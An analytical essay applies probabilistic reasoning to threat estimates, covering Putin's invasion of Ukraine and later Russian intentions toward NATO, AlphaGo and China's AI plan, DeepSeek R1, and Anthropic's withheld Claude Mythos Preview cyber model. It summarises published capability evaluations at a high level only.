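Suppose two officials in the summer of 2021 each give a 40% chance that Putin is an expansionist. They think an expansionist has a 30% chance of invading Ukraine within a year, and a non-expansionist a 5% chance. These figures imply a 15% chance of invasion. If Putin invades, their probability that he is an expansionist should rise to 80%. If he does not invade within the year, it should fall to 33%.

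The first official then sees convincing intelligence and raises his estimate of the chance of invasion to 90%. He should change his mind about Putin before the invasion begins. His new estimate about Putin is 90% of 80% plus 10% of 33%, or about 75%. The second official does not believe the intelligence.

| Probability that Putin is an expansionist | Summer 2021 | Eve of the invasion | After the invasion |
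|---|---|---|---|
| Official who believes the intelligence | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Official who does not | 40% | 40% | 80% |

On 24 February the first official's estimate moves by five points and the second's by forty. The first official's estimate moves less because he had already learned almost everything about Putin's type that he could learn from the invasion. The difference does not mean that the invasion was much stronger evidence for the second official, or that the first was too stubborn to learn from it.

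Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the German armed forces, though his opinion of Putin need not have changed as much as his policy. American officials had much less to revise about Putin's intentions, but his army surprised them a few days after the invasion, and they had to revise their estimate of it a good deal. One former senior intelligence official told The Intercept that the CIA "got it completely wrong".

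Mearsheimer did not change his explanation. He wrote that Western leaders began describing Russia as bent on dominating Ukraine only after the 2014 crisis, because they could not admit they had provoked it. People who thought Russia's aims were imperial also believed the 2022 invasion had proved them right, since they had warned that Putin might go after the rest of Ukraine. If both explanations made a larger attack likely once Ukraine kept moving west, the attack could do little to show which was right.

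Finland's entry into NATO in 2023 is a better test, because it more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Russia did not attack, which is evidence against the view that it fears enlargement in general. This is weaker evidence against Mearsheimer's narrower claim about Ukraine, and Russia had few troops to spare for Finland anyway.

### What the scale of the invasion ruled out

The march on Kyiv ruled out some of the more hopeful readings of 2014. A leader who wanted only the naval base in Crimea, or influence in the Russian-speaking east, had no need to overthrow the government. Putin had apparently improvised the seizure of Crimea, but he prepared the 2022 invasion for months and went ahead after Burns warned him that the consequences would be severe.

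But Russia's losses in the war are weaker evidence of Putin's aims than they seem. The FSB expected the Ukrainian government to collapse in days, much as Kim Il Sung had promised Stalin a three-day war. If Putin believed the FSB, his decision to invade showed that he would use a large army for a quick victory, but not whether he would have chosen the war that followed.

Putin's decision to keep fighting is better evidence of his intentions. Estonian World's *Foreign intelligence* (2026) reports the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's count of about a million Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded in nearly four years. An opportunist, in Yarhi-Milo's sense, holds back when the sacrifice looks large, which suggests that Putin is not one. However, NTV's *Alman Dış İstihbaratı* (2026) reports another explanation from Martin Jäger, the head of the BND. He thinks Putin long ago passed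 the point where he could stop without endangering his power at home, and that he needs a success to justify the losses. A leader in that position might continue a war that he would not have started had he foreseen the losses. Putin's persistence is therefore good evidence that he will be hard to dissuade in Ukraine, but weaker evidence that he would start another war expecting similar losses.

The invasion did little to settle whether Russia would attack a NATO member. No country had promised to fight for Ukraine, whereas NATO's Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Putin could want to recover every former Soviet republic and still leave Estonia alone because he believes the United States would defend it. An analyst cannot infer whether he believes this from the fact that he wanted Kyiv.

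Russia's conduct towards NATO members since then gives mixed evidence. Babel's *Intelligence* reports that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service believes Moscow tries not to provoke a direct response from the alliance, and uses sabotage, cyberattacks and drones instead. Some of the incidents may have been accidents, such as when a drone hit an apartment building in Romania in May 2026 while Russian forces were attacking a Ukrainian port nearby. In August, airport staff at Leipzig in Germany found a drone carrying military-grade explosives, which is much harder to explain as an accident. An American defence official told CNN that the drone belonged to a Russian intelligence service (carried by CP24 as *U.S. intel assesses Putin could launch attack aimed at testing NATO unity*, 2026).

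### Official estimates of Russian intentions towards NATO

U.S. intelligence agencies have gradually become more worried about Russia. In Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* (2026), Simon Saradzhyan compared their annual threat assessments of 2025 and 2026. The agencies warned of "unintended escalation" between Russia and NATO in 2025, and of both "inadvertent and deliberate escalation" in March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They wrote that Russia wants equal standing with the United States and is trying to reshape global politics, restore its sphere of influence in the former Soviet Union, especially Ukraine, and stop NATO from expanding there. That wording leaves the position of the Baltic states unclear, since they were part of the Soviet Union and now belong to NATO.

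By August the agencies were taking the possibility of a limited attack more seriously. *US intelligence on alarm* (Williams, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that American analysts had considered direct Russian action against a NATO member unlikely until the beginning of the year, but now thought it could come between autumn 2026 and 2029. The possibilities ranged from cyberattacks, to unidentified armed groups occupying a strip of border territory, to a small invasion, which analysts gave a low but rising probability. CNN's sources said Putin might escalate if he could not find a face-saving way out of Ukraine, and one thought the Baltic states or Poland were the most likely targets.

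*U.S. Intelligence Sees Risk Putin Could Test NATO* (The Intellectualist, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that officials thought Putin had become more willing to test whether the allies, and Washington in particular, would respond. In the terms used for Korea in 1950, this is a test of will. Officials saw little evidence that he wanted a wider war, and the agencies had not concluded that his ambitions had grown.

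European officials were more sceptical, or at least more careful about what they denied. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe sees no evidence Russia will attack NATO, report says* (2026), some of them told Bloomberg later in August that they had no evidence that Russia was preparing a conventional attack and no sign that the posture of its forces had changed. But they warned of sabotage and false-flag operations, in which Russia would disguise its own attack as somebody else's.

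The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) judged that Russia had no intention of attacking any NATO member in the coming year, and expected to reach much the same judgment the year after. It credited this partly to European rearmament, so its estimate describes a Russia that is being deterred rather than one that is content. On 5 October 2026 Jäger, the head of German intelligence, told the German parliament that Germany was at risk of "being drawn into an armed conflict" with Russia, whose policy he called revisionist and expansionist. He saw no sign of a large attack on NATO, but thought limited military action was possible, particularly in the Baltic states (UNN, *Head of German intelligence warns of the threat of an "armed conflict" with Russia*, 2026).

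These statements conflict less than the headlines about them. Russia might launch no large attack within a year and still perhaps launch a small one by 2029. The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh two kinds of evidence. The European officials who spoke to Bloomberg relied on the position of Russian forces, which is good evidence about a large invasion, because one takes months to prepare, but poor evidence about a small operation, such as forty armed men crossing a river at night. The American estimate of Putin's willingness to test the alliance would be relevant to a small operation, but outsiders cannot see the evidence behind it, and the doubters in 2022 had the same difficulty.

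### Official estimates of Russian capability

The agencies disagree more plainly about what Russia can do. The American assessment of March 2026 held that Russian ground forces had grown despite their losses, and the air force and navy were intact and arguably more capable than before the invasion. The Estonians stressed that Russia had used up most of the military stocks it inherited from the Soviet Union. Both can be right, since an army can gain soldiers while its reserve of tanks shrinks.

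By December the balance of manpower looked worse for Moscow. A senior NATO official put Russian losses in 2026 at about 450,000 and recruitment at about 415,000, according to UNN's *NATO warned of an intensification of Russian missile and drone attacks* (2026). Some of the wounded will return to duty, so the shortfall is probably smaller than the gap between those figures. The official also said that Russia was producing more missiles than ever and had begun to stockpile them. Russia was therefore building up the weapons it would use to threaten European cities. Meanwhile, its army was advancing about one square kilometre a day, according to UA.News' *NATO predicts that the war in Ukraine will continue next year* (2026).

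The estimates differ most on how long Russia would need to recover after a ceasefire. In February 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service estimated that, once the war in Ukraine ended, Russia could fight a local war against a neighbour within about six months, a regional war around the Baltic Sea within about two years, and possibly a large war in Europe within about five years if the United States stayed out. TSN's *Чи нападе Росія на НАТО протягом року* reports that in December 2026 the NATO official said Russia would need several years to prepare even a limited attack on a member. Russia's losses in the nearly two years between the estimates may explain part of the difference, and the neighbour in the Danish six-month estimate might not be a NATO member. The difference still matters because a government that plans on six months will spend its money very differently from one that plans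 on several years.

Saradzhyan had also collected earlier forecasts of a war between Russia and NATO. Forecasters most often expected Russia to attack in 2027 or 2028, but to be capable of attacking in 2030. Someone who combined these forecasts would expect Russia to attack two or three years before it was ready. That expectation is less absurd than it sounds, but perhaps no forecaster held it, because different people made the two sets of forecasts.

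### Does a weaker army mean a smaller threat?

Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, has called Russia's sabotage in Europe a "sign of weakness" and said that Russia is in no position to attack the alliance, according to UA.News' *Rutte sees no threat of a military attack by Russia*. The argument behind such statements is sound but incomplete. A threat estimate is the product of capability and willingness to act, so it can fall while the adversary becomes more hostile.

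Suppose that before 2022 an analyst gave Russia a 60% chance of being able to conquer a Baltic state, and a 2% chance per year of trying if it could. The threat was the product of the two, 1.2% per year. After watching the war, the analyst lowers the first estimate to 20% and raises the second to 5%. The threat has fallen to 1% per year, even though the estimated chance that Russia would attack if it could has more than doubled.

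The result depends heavily on Russia's aim. In September the International Institute for Strategic Studies ran an exercise in which Russia attacked Estonia in 2029. According to UA.News' *一场军事演习模拟了俄罗斯联邦于2029年对爱沙尼亚的进攻*, Russian troops crossed the Narva river and took about 135 square kilometres, some 0.3% of the country. The defenders held every large town, but by the end of the third day some Estonian and allied units had only about a third of their fighting strength left. This would be a failed conquest, but it might be enough if Moscow only wanted to test whether the allies would fight for a small piece of Estonia. An army that performed badly in Ukraine could still manage that.

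Weakness also deters a government only if its leaders know about it. LB.ua's *У НАТО не бачать змін на наступний рік щодо загрози нападу Росії* (2026) reports that the NATO official who thought an attack unlikely within a year added that Moscow had gone to war before with bad intelligence and too few troops. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Russia could conquer a Baltic state, but a 70% chance that its generals would persuade Putin it could. If, once persuaded, he would have a 5% chance of trying, the chance of an attempt is 3.5%, not the 1% we would get by using Russia's real ability. Most such attempts would fail, but they would still start a war between nuclear powers.

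Putin may have lost that kind of optimism after the failure at Kyiv. Jäger believes that Russia knows how limited its military and economic resources are, but makes up for this with resolve and a willingness to take risks, because it assumes that Europeans will give way under pressure. If he is right, the Russian army's poor performance should make a large invasion seem much less likely, a limited attack only slightly less likely, and sabotage more likely, since a hostile government can still carry out sabotage with limited resources.

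The reduction is also temporary, since much of it is due to Russian troops being busy in Ukraine. Estonian officials expect that a ceasefire would let Moscow move tens of thousands of experienced soldiers west while its arms factories kept running at full speed. Do Rzeczy's *Ukraińcy ostrzegają* quotes a senior Estonian intelligence official as saying that Estonians, who had been afraid of the war, now feared its end.

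## AlphaGo in 2016–17 and DeepSeek in 2025

Companies built the AI systems AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1, and neither system attacked anyone. Yet Chinese officers took AlphaGo as a display of American power, and American politicians took R1 as a display of Chinese power. Observers first had to decide how much a company's product revealed about its government. This question didn't arise with the march on Kyiv, which was clearly a government's act, or with Sputnik, since Eisenhower could assume that the rocket that launched it belonged to the Soviet state.

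### Two matches of Go

Go is an ancient Chinese board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo from neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. Some networks proposed moves and others estimated which side was winning. AlphaGo learned first from games between human experts and then by playing against itself.

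In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. In May 2017, at Wuzhen in eastern China, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, by three games to none. As late as 2014 people had expected such wins to take another decade, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. The matches were therefore good evidence that AI was advancing faster than most people had thought.

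### What Chinese officers concluded

*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Elsa Kania, 2017) reports that the first match led to high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It was unusual for the PLA to learn from a game, since it usually learns from other countries' wars. According to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), PLA strategists thought AlphaGo had shown that a machine could do the kind of analysis and planning that war requires, perhaps better than a human commander. Some expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when fighting would become too fast for human decisions. Others warned that AI was not all-powerful. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the PLA also took AlphaGo, together with AI successes at poker, as proof that AI could be applied to wargames.

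AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was weak evidence that similar methods could direct an army, because the program would have won whether or not they could. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A commander has none of these advantages. Success at poker was better evidence, because poker players hide their cards.

The PLA's later progress suggests that the more excited strategists expected too much too soon. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled command as still a distant prospect, partly because the PLA is short of trustworthy data. A Taipei Times (2025) review of recent patents, tenders and papers found interest in more modest tools, such as software that quickly analyses satellite and drone images. The PLA had also invited bids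 for robot dogs that would scout for threats together.

Chinese officers drew conclusions about the United States as well as about AI. For a doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Wenquan Xiao examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used synthetic control, which combines comparable series of data, to estimate what would have happened without AlphaGo. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo compared with that estimate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a passage in which Xiao adds that the writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

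The method cannot easily separate AlphaGo's effect from that of anything else that drew officers' attention to AI in the same months. The most likely alternative is the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy for keeping the US military lead through AI and robotics, which PLA researchers followed closely. China's total AI research output may also have changed less than its military output did. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020) examined 60 years of abstracts and found that AI publications in both countries had grown with "remarkable regularity". The two findings are compatible if AlphaGo turned officers towards AI without doing much to speed up Chinese research as a whole.

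The Third Offset was also much better evidence of American military aims than AlphaGo was, because the Pentagon had announced it and was paying for it. Kania reports that the PLA already saw the United States as a powerful adversary and feared a "technological surprise attack". She describes how AlphaGo changed officers' ideas about what AI could do, but mentions no change in their view of American intentions.

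### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The aim was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who invests in Chinese AI, later called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China.

The most direct evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, they told *The New York Times* that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. An article posted by CNAS (2017), an American think tank, adds that the two had helped to shape the plan and thought the games had galvanised politicians. They were in a position to know, but they worked on AI and wanted the government to invest in it, so the story served their interests. Saying that the defeats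 "played a role" is also a modest claim.

The order of events suggests that the government was already moving.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, covers robotics and self-driving cars |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | China issues a three-year plan for its AI industry |
| August 2016 | A five-year science plan calls for progress in AI |
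| Spring 2017 | The premier's annual work report includes AI for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China releases the New Generation plan |

The three-year plan came out only two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, so officials had probably begun drafting it before he lost. Ke Jie's defeat came less than eight weeks before the July plan. That is very late to have inspired the plan, though it may have helped the plan through its last stages.

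Other people had been pressing for such a plan for their own reasons. Kania notes that Li Yanhong, the head of the search company Baidu, was promoting a national "China Brain" project as early as 2015. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. Within two weeks of the plan's release, its translators published an analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). They attributed the plan to China's tradition of central planning and to a declining science ministry that wanted to stay relevant, and did not mention AlphaGo.

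If the matches had shocked the top leadership, it would probably also have reacted sooner. Johnson (2025) describes a Politburo study session in October 2018, two and a half years after the first match, as one of the first times the leaders explicitly presented AI as a source of national power.

AlphaGo probably raised the priority of a programme that was already under way, much as the Korean War had done for NSC-68. Some later accounts claim a larger effect. Harvard's Belfer Center called the defeat a jolt as dramatic as the launch of Sputnik, but Lee himself had written that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, 2021).

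### What was surprising about R1

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. On one set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. DeepSeek also let anyone download and modify R1, which OpenAI did not allow with o1.

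The reported training cost of under $6 million impressed investors most. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and American companies were planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Donald Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry.

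The figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the general model from which it made R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of chip use and assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covered only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures are compatible because the first covers chip rental for the final training of one model, while the second covers the company's total hardware spending.

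Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month that V3 roughly fit the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He said that one of these, his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $20 million, an equally good model should have cost about $7 million nine months later. If it cost $30 million, the expected figure is about $11 million, and DeepSeek spent roughly half that. V3 was therefore slightly to considerably cheaper than the trend implied, but the saving was nowhere near the tenfold or hundredfold that some people imagined. Amodei was a competitor who wanted tighter chip controls, but anyone could check his arithmetic.

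Much of the shock came from inattention. The cost figure had been public for a month before the market fell. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes that outside assessments had identified DeepSeek as a sophisticated innovator well before R1.

### What R1 showed about Chinese capability

Americans could fairly conclude that at least one Chinese company was able to follow the best American ones within months. Later evidence supports this. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models still trailed the best American models, especially at software and cyber tasks. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by June 2026 Chinese models had come closer, faster than intelligence agencies had expected. It cites a ranking that placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the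 running cost, so DeepSeek was evidently not the only Chinese company able to keep close to the American leaders.

There was less support for the conclusion that chip controls had failed. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first American rules. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, so a model trained on it would be weak evidence of how well the tighter rules worked. If DeepSeek had also used smuggled chips, R1 would be evidence of poor enforcement. The Jamestown Foundation reports data suggesting that Chinese firms could be getting banned chips through Singapore, but DeepSeek denies training on illegal imports.

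American companies have also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI did so soon after R1 appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its model Claude. Both accusers compete with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot see their logs. If they are right, R1 was still as useful to whoever downloaded it, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could ever take the lead, because distillation requires a better model to learn from.

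### What R1 showed about DeepSeek's ties to the state

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which treated the company as a threat to American security. The report said DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored answers to suit the Party, had very probably copied American models and appeared to use restricted chips.

The charge about data was sound, since DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. R1 was also censored, as anyone could confirm by asking it about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But Chinese rules require every public chatbot to respect the Party's limits, so an independent company would have censored its model about as surely as a state-run one. The censorship therefore showed that DeepSeek obeyed Chinese law, but very little about how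 close it was to the government.

Other evidence of state ties was also weak. The Jamestown Foundation points out that DeepSeek and High-Flyer are based in a heavily subsidised technology corridor, and that DeepSeek's presence in Beijing has fuelled online speculation about state support. Many other companies are based in such places. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping in February 2025, but R1 was famous by then, so even a government that had previously ignored the company would have wanted to meet him.

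In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that PLA procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. The PLA certainly uses the models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that pilots were under way and that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into military tools. But these companies, like anyone in the United States, could download the models without DeepSeek's help. Although the procurement records strongly suggest that the PLA wants the models, they are weak evidence that DeepSeek is willingly helping it. The official may have had secret evidence of direct help, but did not publish any.

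### What R1 showed about Chinese aims

A Chinese government would welcome a company like DeepSeek whether it wanted richer factories and cheaper hospitals or a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Some Americans nevertheless took R1 as proof that Beijing was racing for such an advantage.

The open release of R1 even counts slightly against a secret sprint. If an observer thought there was a 40% chance that Beijing was sprinting, and that a sprinting government would have a 20% chance of letting a company publish its best model while any other Chinese government would have a 60% chance, the release should lower the observer's estimate to about 18%. But Beijing may not have been paying attention to DeepSeek. If there was a 70% chance that it wasn't, and an unsupervised DeepSeek had a 60% chance of publishing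 whether or not Beijing was sprinting, the estimate falls only to about 35%.

Government policy is better evidence of the government's aims. Matt Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* explains that China's AI+ plan of August 2025 is meant to spread AI applications through the economy, society and government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. These omissions are weak evidence, because a government with a secret programme would leave it out of its published plans. Transformer's stronger point is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control. A state-led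 sprint to AGI would probably need such an effort, which would be hard to hide.

Other scholars see more rivalry. Williams (2025) argues that Xi's determination is mobilising the Party, cities and companies to overtake the United States in AI. Kania (2025) finds that the PLA sees the use of AI in command as a chance to challenge the military dominance of the United States and NATO. These views are compatible with a plan for diffusion, since a government can want AI mainly for growth while its army wants it for war, and the army has more to draw on when AI is used throughout the economy. R1 helps little in choosing between the accounts, and Williams and Kania rely on Chinese policy and military writing that would have been much the same without it.

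### From a company to a state

One view is that companies pursue profit, so their products are no evidence of what governments want. AlphaGo fits this view well. Google had left the Chinese search market in 2010, and some observers saw the Wuzhen match as an effort to win goodwill and get back in, which is almost the opposite of an American show of force. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. An officer in Beijing who had treated the company as an arm of the American state would have been badly wrong about it that year.

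The other view is that states can take or buy what companies build. Patell and Guest give several reasons why a rival might worry about American companies. The US government can buy their systems, as it did in 2025 through contracts worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also become more closely involved with them later, and even if the links are weak, rivals may wrongly believe they are strong. China has an explicit policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces are supposed to benefit from civilian technology. Its Ministry of State Security and a PLA regional command have used a private company's translation system. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, describe AI as central to Beijing's plans for a stronger military.

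Each view is right about a different half of the threat estimate. A company's product can raise the estimate of what a state can do, since the state may obtain it, and the company's willingness matters little here. But the product is poor evidence of what the state plans to do, unless the state paid for the work, directed it or decided when to reveal it.

The estimate of capability should be lowered too. Kania found that the PLA had tended to buy from the state defence industry, that private companies were not always eager to work with it, and that some civilian methods were hard to retrain on military data. The contracts for DeepSeek-based tools suggest that the first of these obstacles has shrunk. But any army can use a model that a company gives away, so it adds less to one country's relative strength than a secret model would.

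### Who gains from a "Sputnik moment"

On 26 January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison obscures the main difficulty, which is that a company built R1, whereas a government built Sputnik. It also evokes a story in which the United States was complacent until Sputnik and then won by spending heavily, which appeals to people who hope to receive government funding.

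Andreessen also had an interest in light regulation. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer lists many similar cases. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its arguments for looser copyright rules. Transformer also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

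The White House used R1 in the same way. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released the model. David Sacks, his AI adviser, then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it, because the order had hamstrung American companies. R1 was evidence that those companies faced strong competition, but not that the order had slowed them down, and their best models were still at least as good as R1.

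Companies also drew lessons about chips that matched their commercial interests. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. In China, too, Lee's investments and Li Yanhong's company stood to benefit if Beijing took AlphaGo seriously, and the 2017 plan gave the science ministry a new AI office.

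Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

A speaker with a stake in the matter can still be right, but a listener can ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing without the event. Andreessen had been warning about Chinese AI for well over a year. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War" on 21 January 2025, six days before R1 shook the markets. Their alarm about R1 was therefore almost no evidence of how much R1 mattered. A change of mind that went against the speaker's own interests would have been much better evidence, for example if Nvidia had concluded from R1 that the government should stop it selling chips to China.

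## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public because the model was so good at breaking into computers. Anyone could watch AlphaGo play or download R1, but foreign governments had to judge what Mythos Preview could do without being able to use it. They also had to judge why an American company was withholding it, and whether the American government had anything to do with the decision.

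### What Anthropic disclosed

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to attack a computer, and a zero-day is a flaw of this kind that nobody had previously discovered. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

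The model improved most at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) named this ability as one of the company's main reasons for limiting access. Cheng and colleagues were most worried by the model's ability to combine several exploits into a complete attack.

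Outsiders could check few of these claims in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents it kept secret, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A hash can show that a document has not changed since the hash was published, but not that the document is accurate. Khrushchev, by contrast, never gave the Americans a date by which they could check his claims about missile production.

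Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the abilities are weak evidence of anyone's intentions. Glaser infers a state's aims from its arms because the state has to choose to buy them, but a company that improves a model's coding also improves its hacking, whether or not it wants to. Anthropic had an interest in saying that it did not train for these abilities. However, OpenAI's next model reached a similar level within weeks, as one would expect if hacking ability comes with general progress.

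### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps.

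The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to an undefended network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test was therefore good evidence of danger to an ordinary company, but much weaker evidence of danger to a military command network.

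AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a constant 45% chance of finishing would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time, so luck could explain much of the rise from 3 to 6. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that simulation before.

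### How far ahead of the trend

AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because the two models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

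*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have been expected in about November 2026. This is a moderate surprise. Like the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the model came earlier than expected, but the surprise was smaller.

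Epoch AI's tests mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use to organisations looking for flaws, so they may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily inspected piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those tools.

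### Which models have caught up

Anthropic's lead over its American competitors shrank quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as for the first version of Mythos Preview it had tested. Epoch AI warns that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better still.

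Chinese models were further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which British and American government testers found "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

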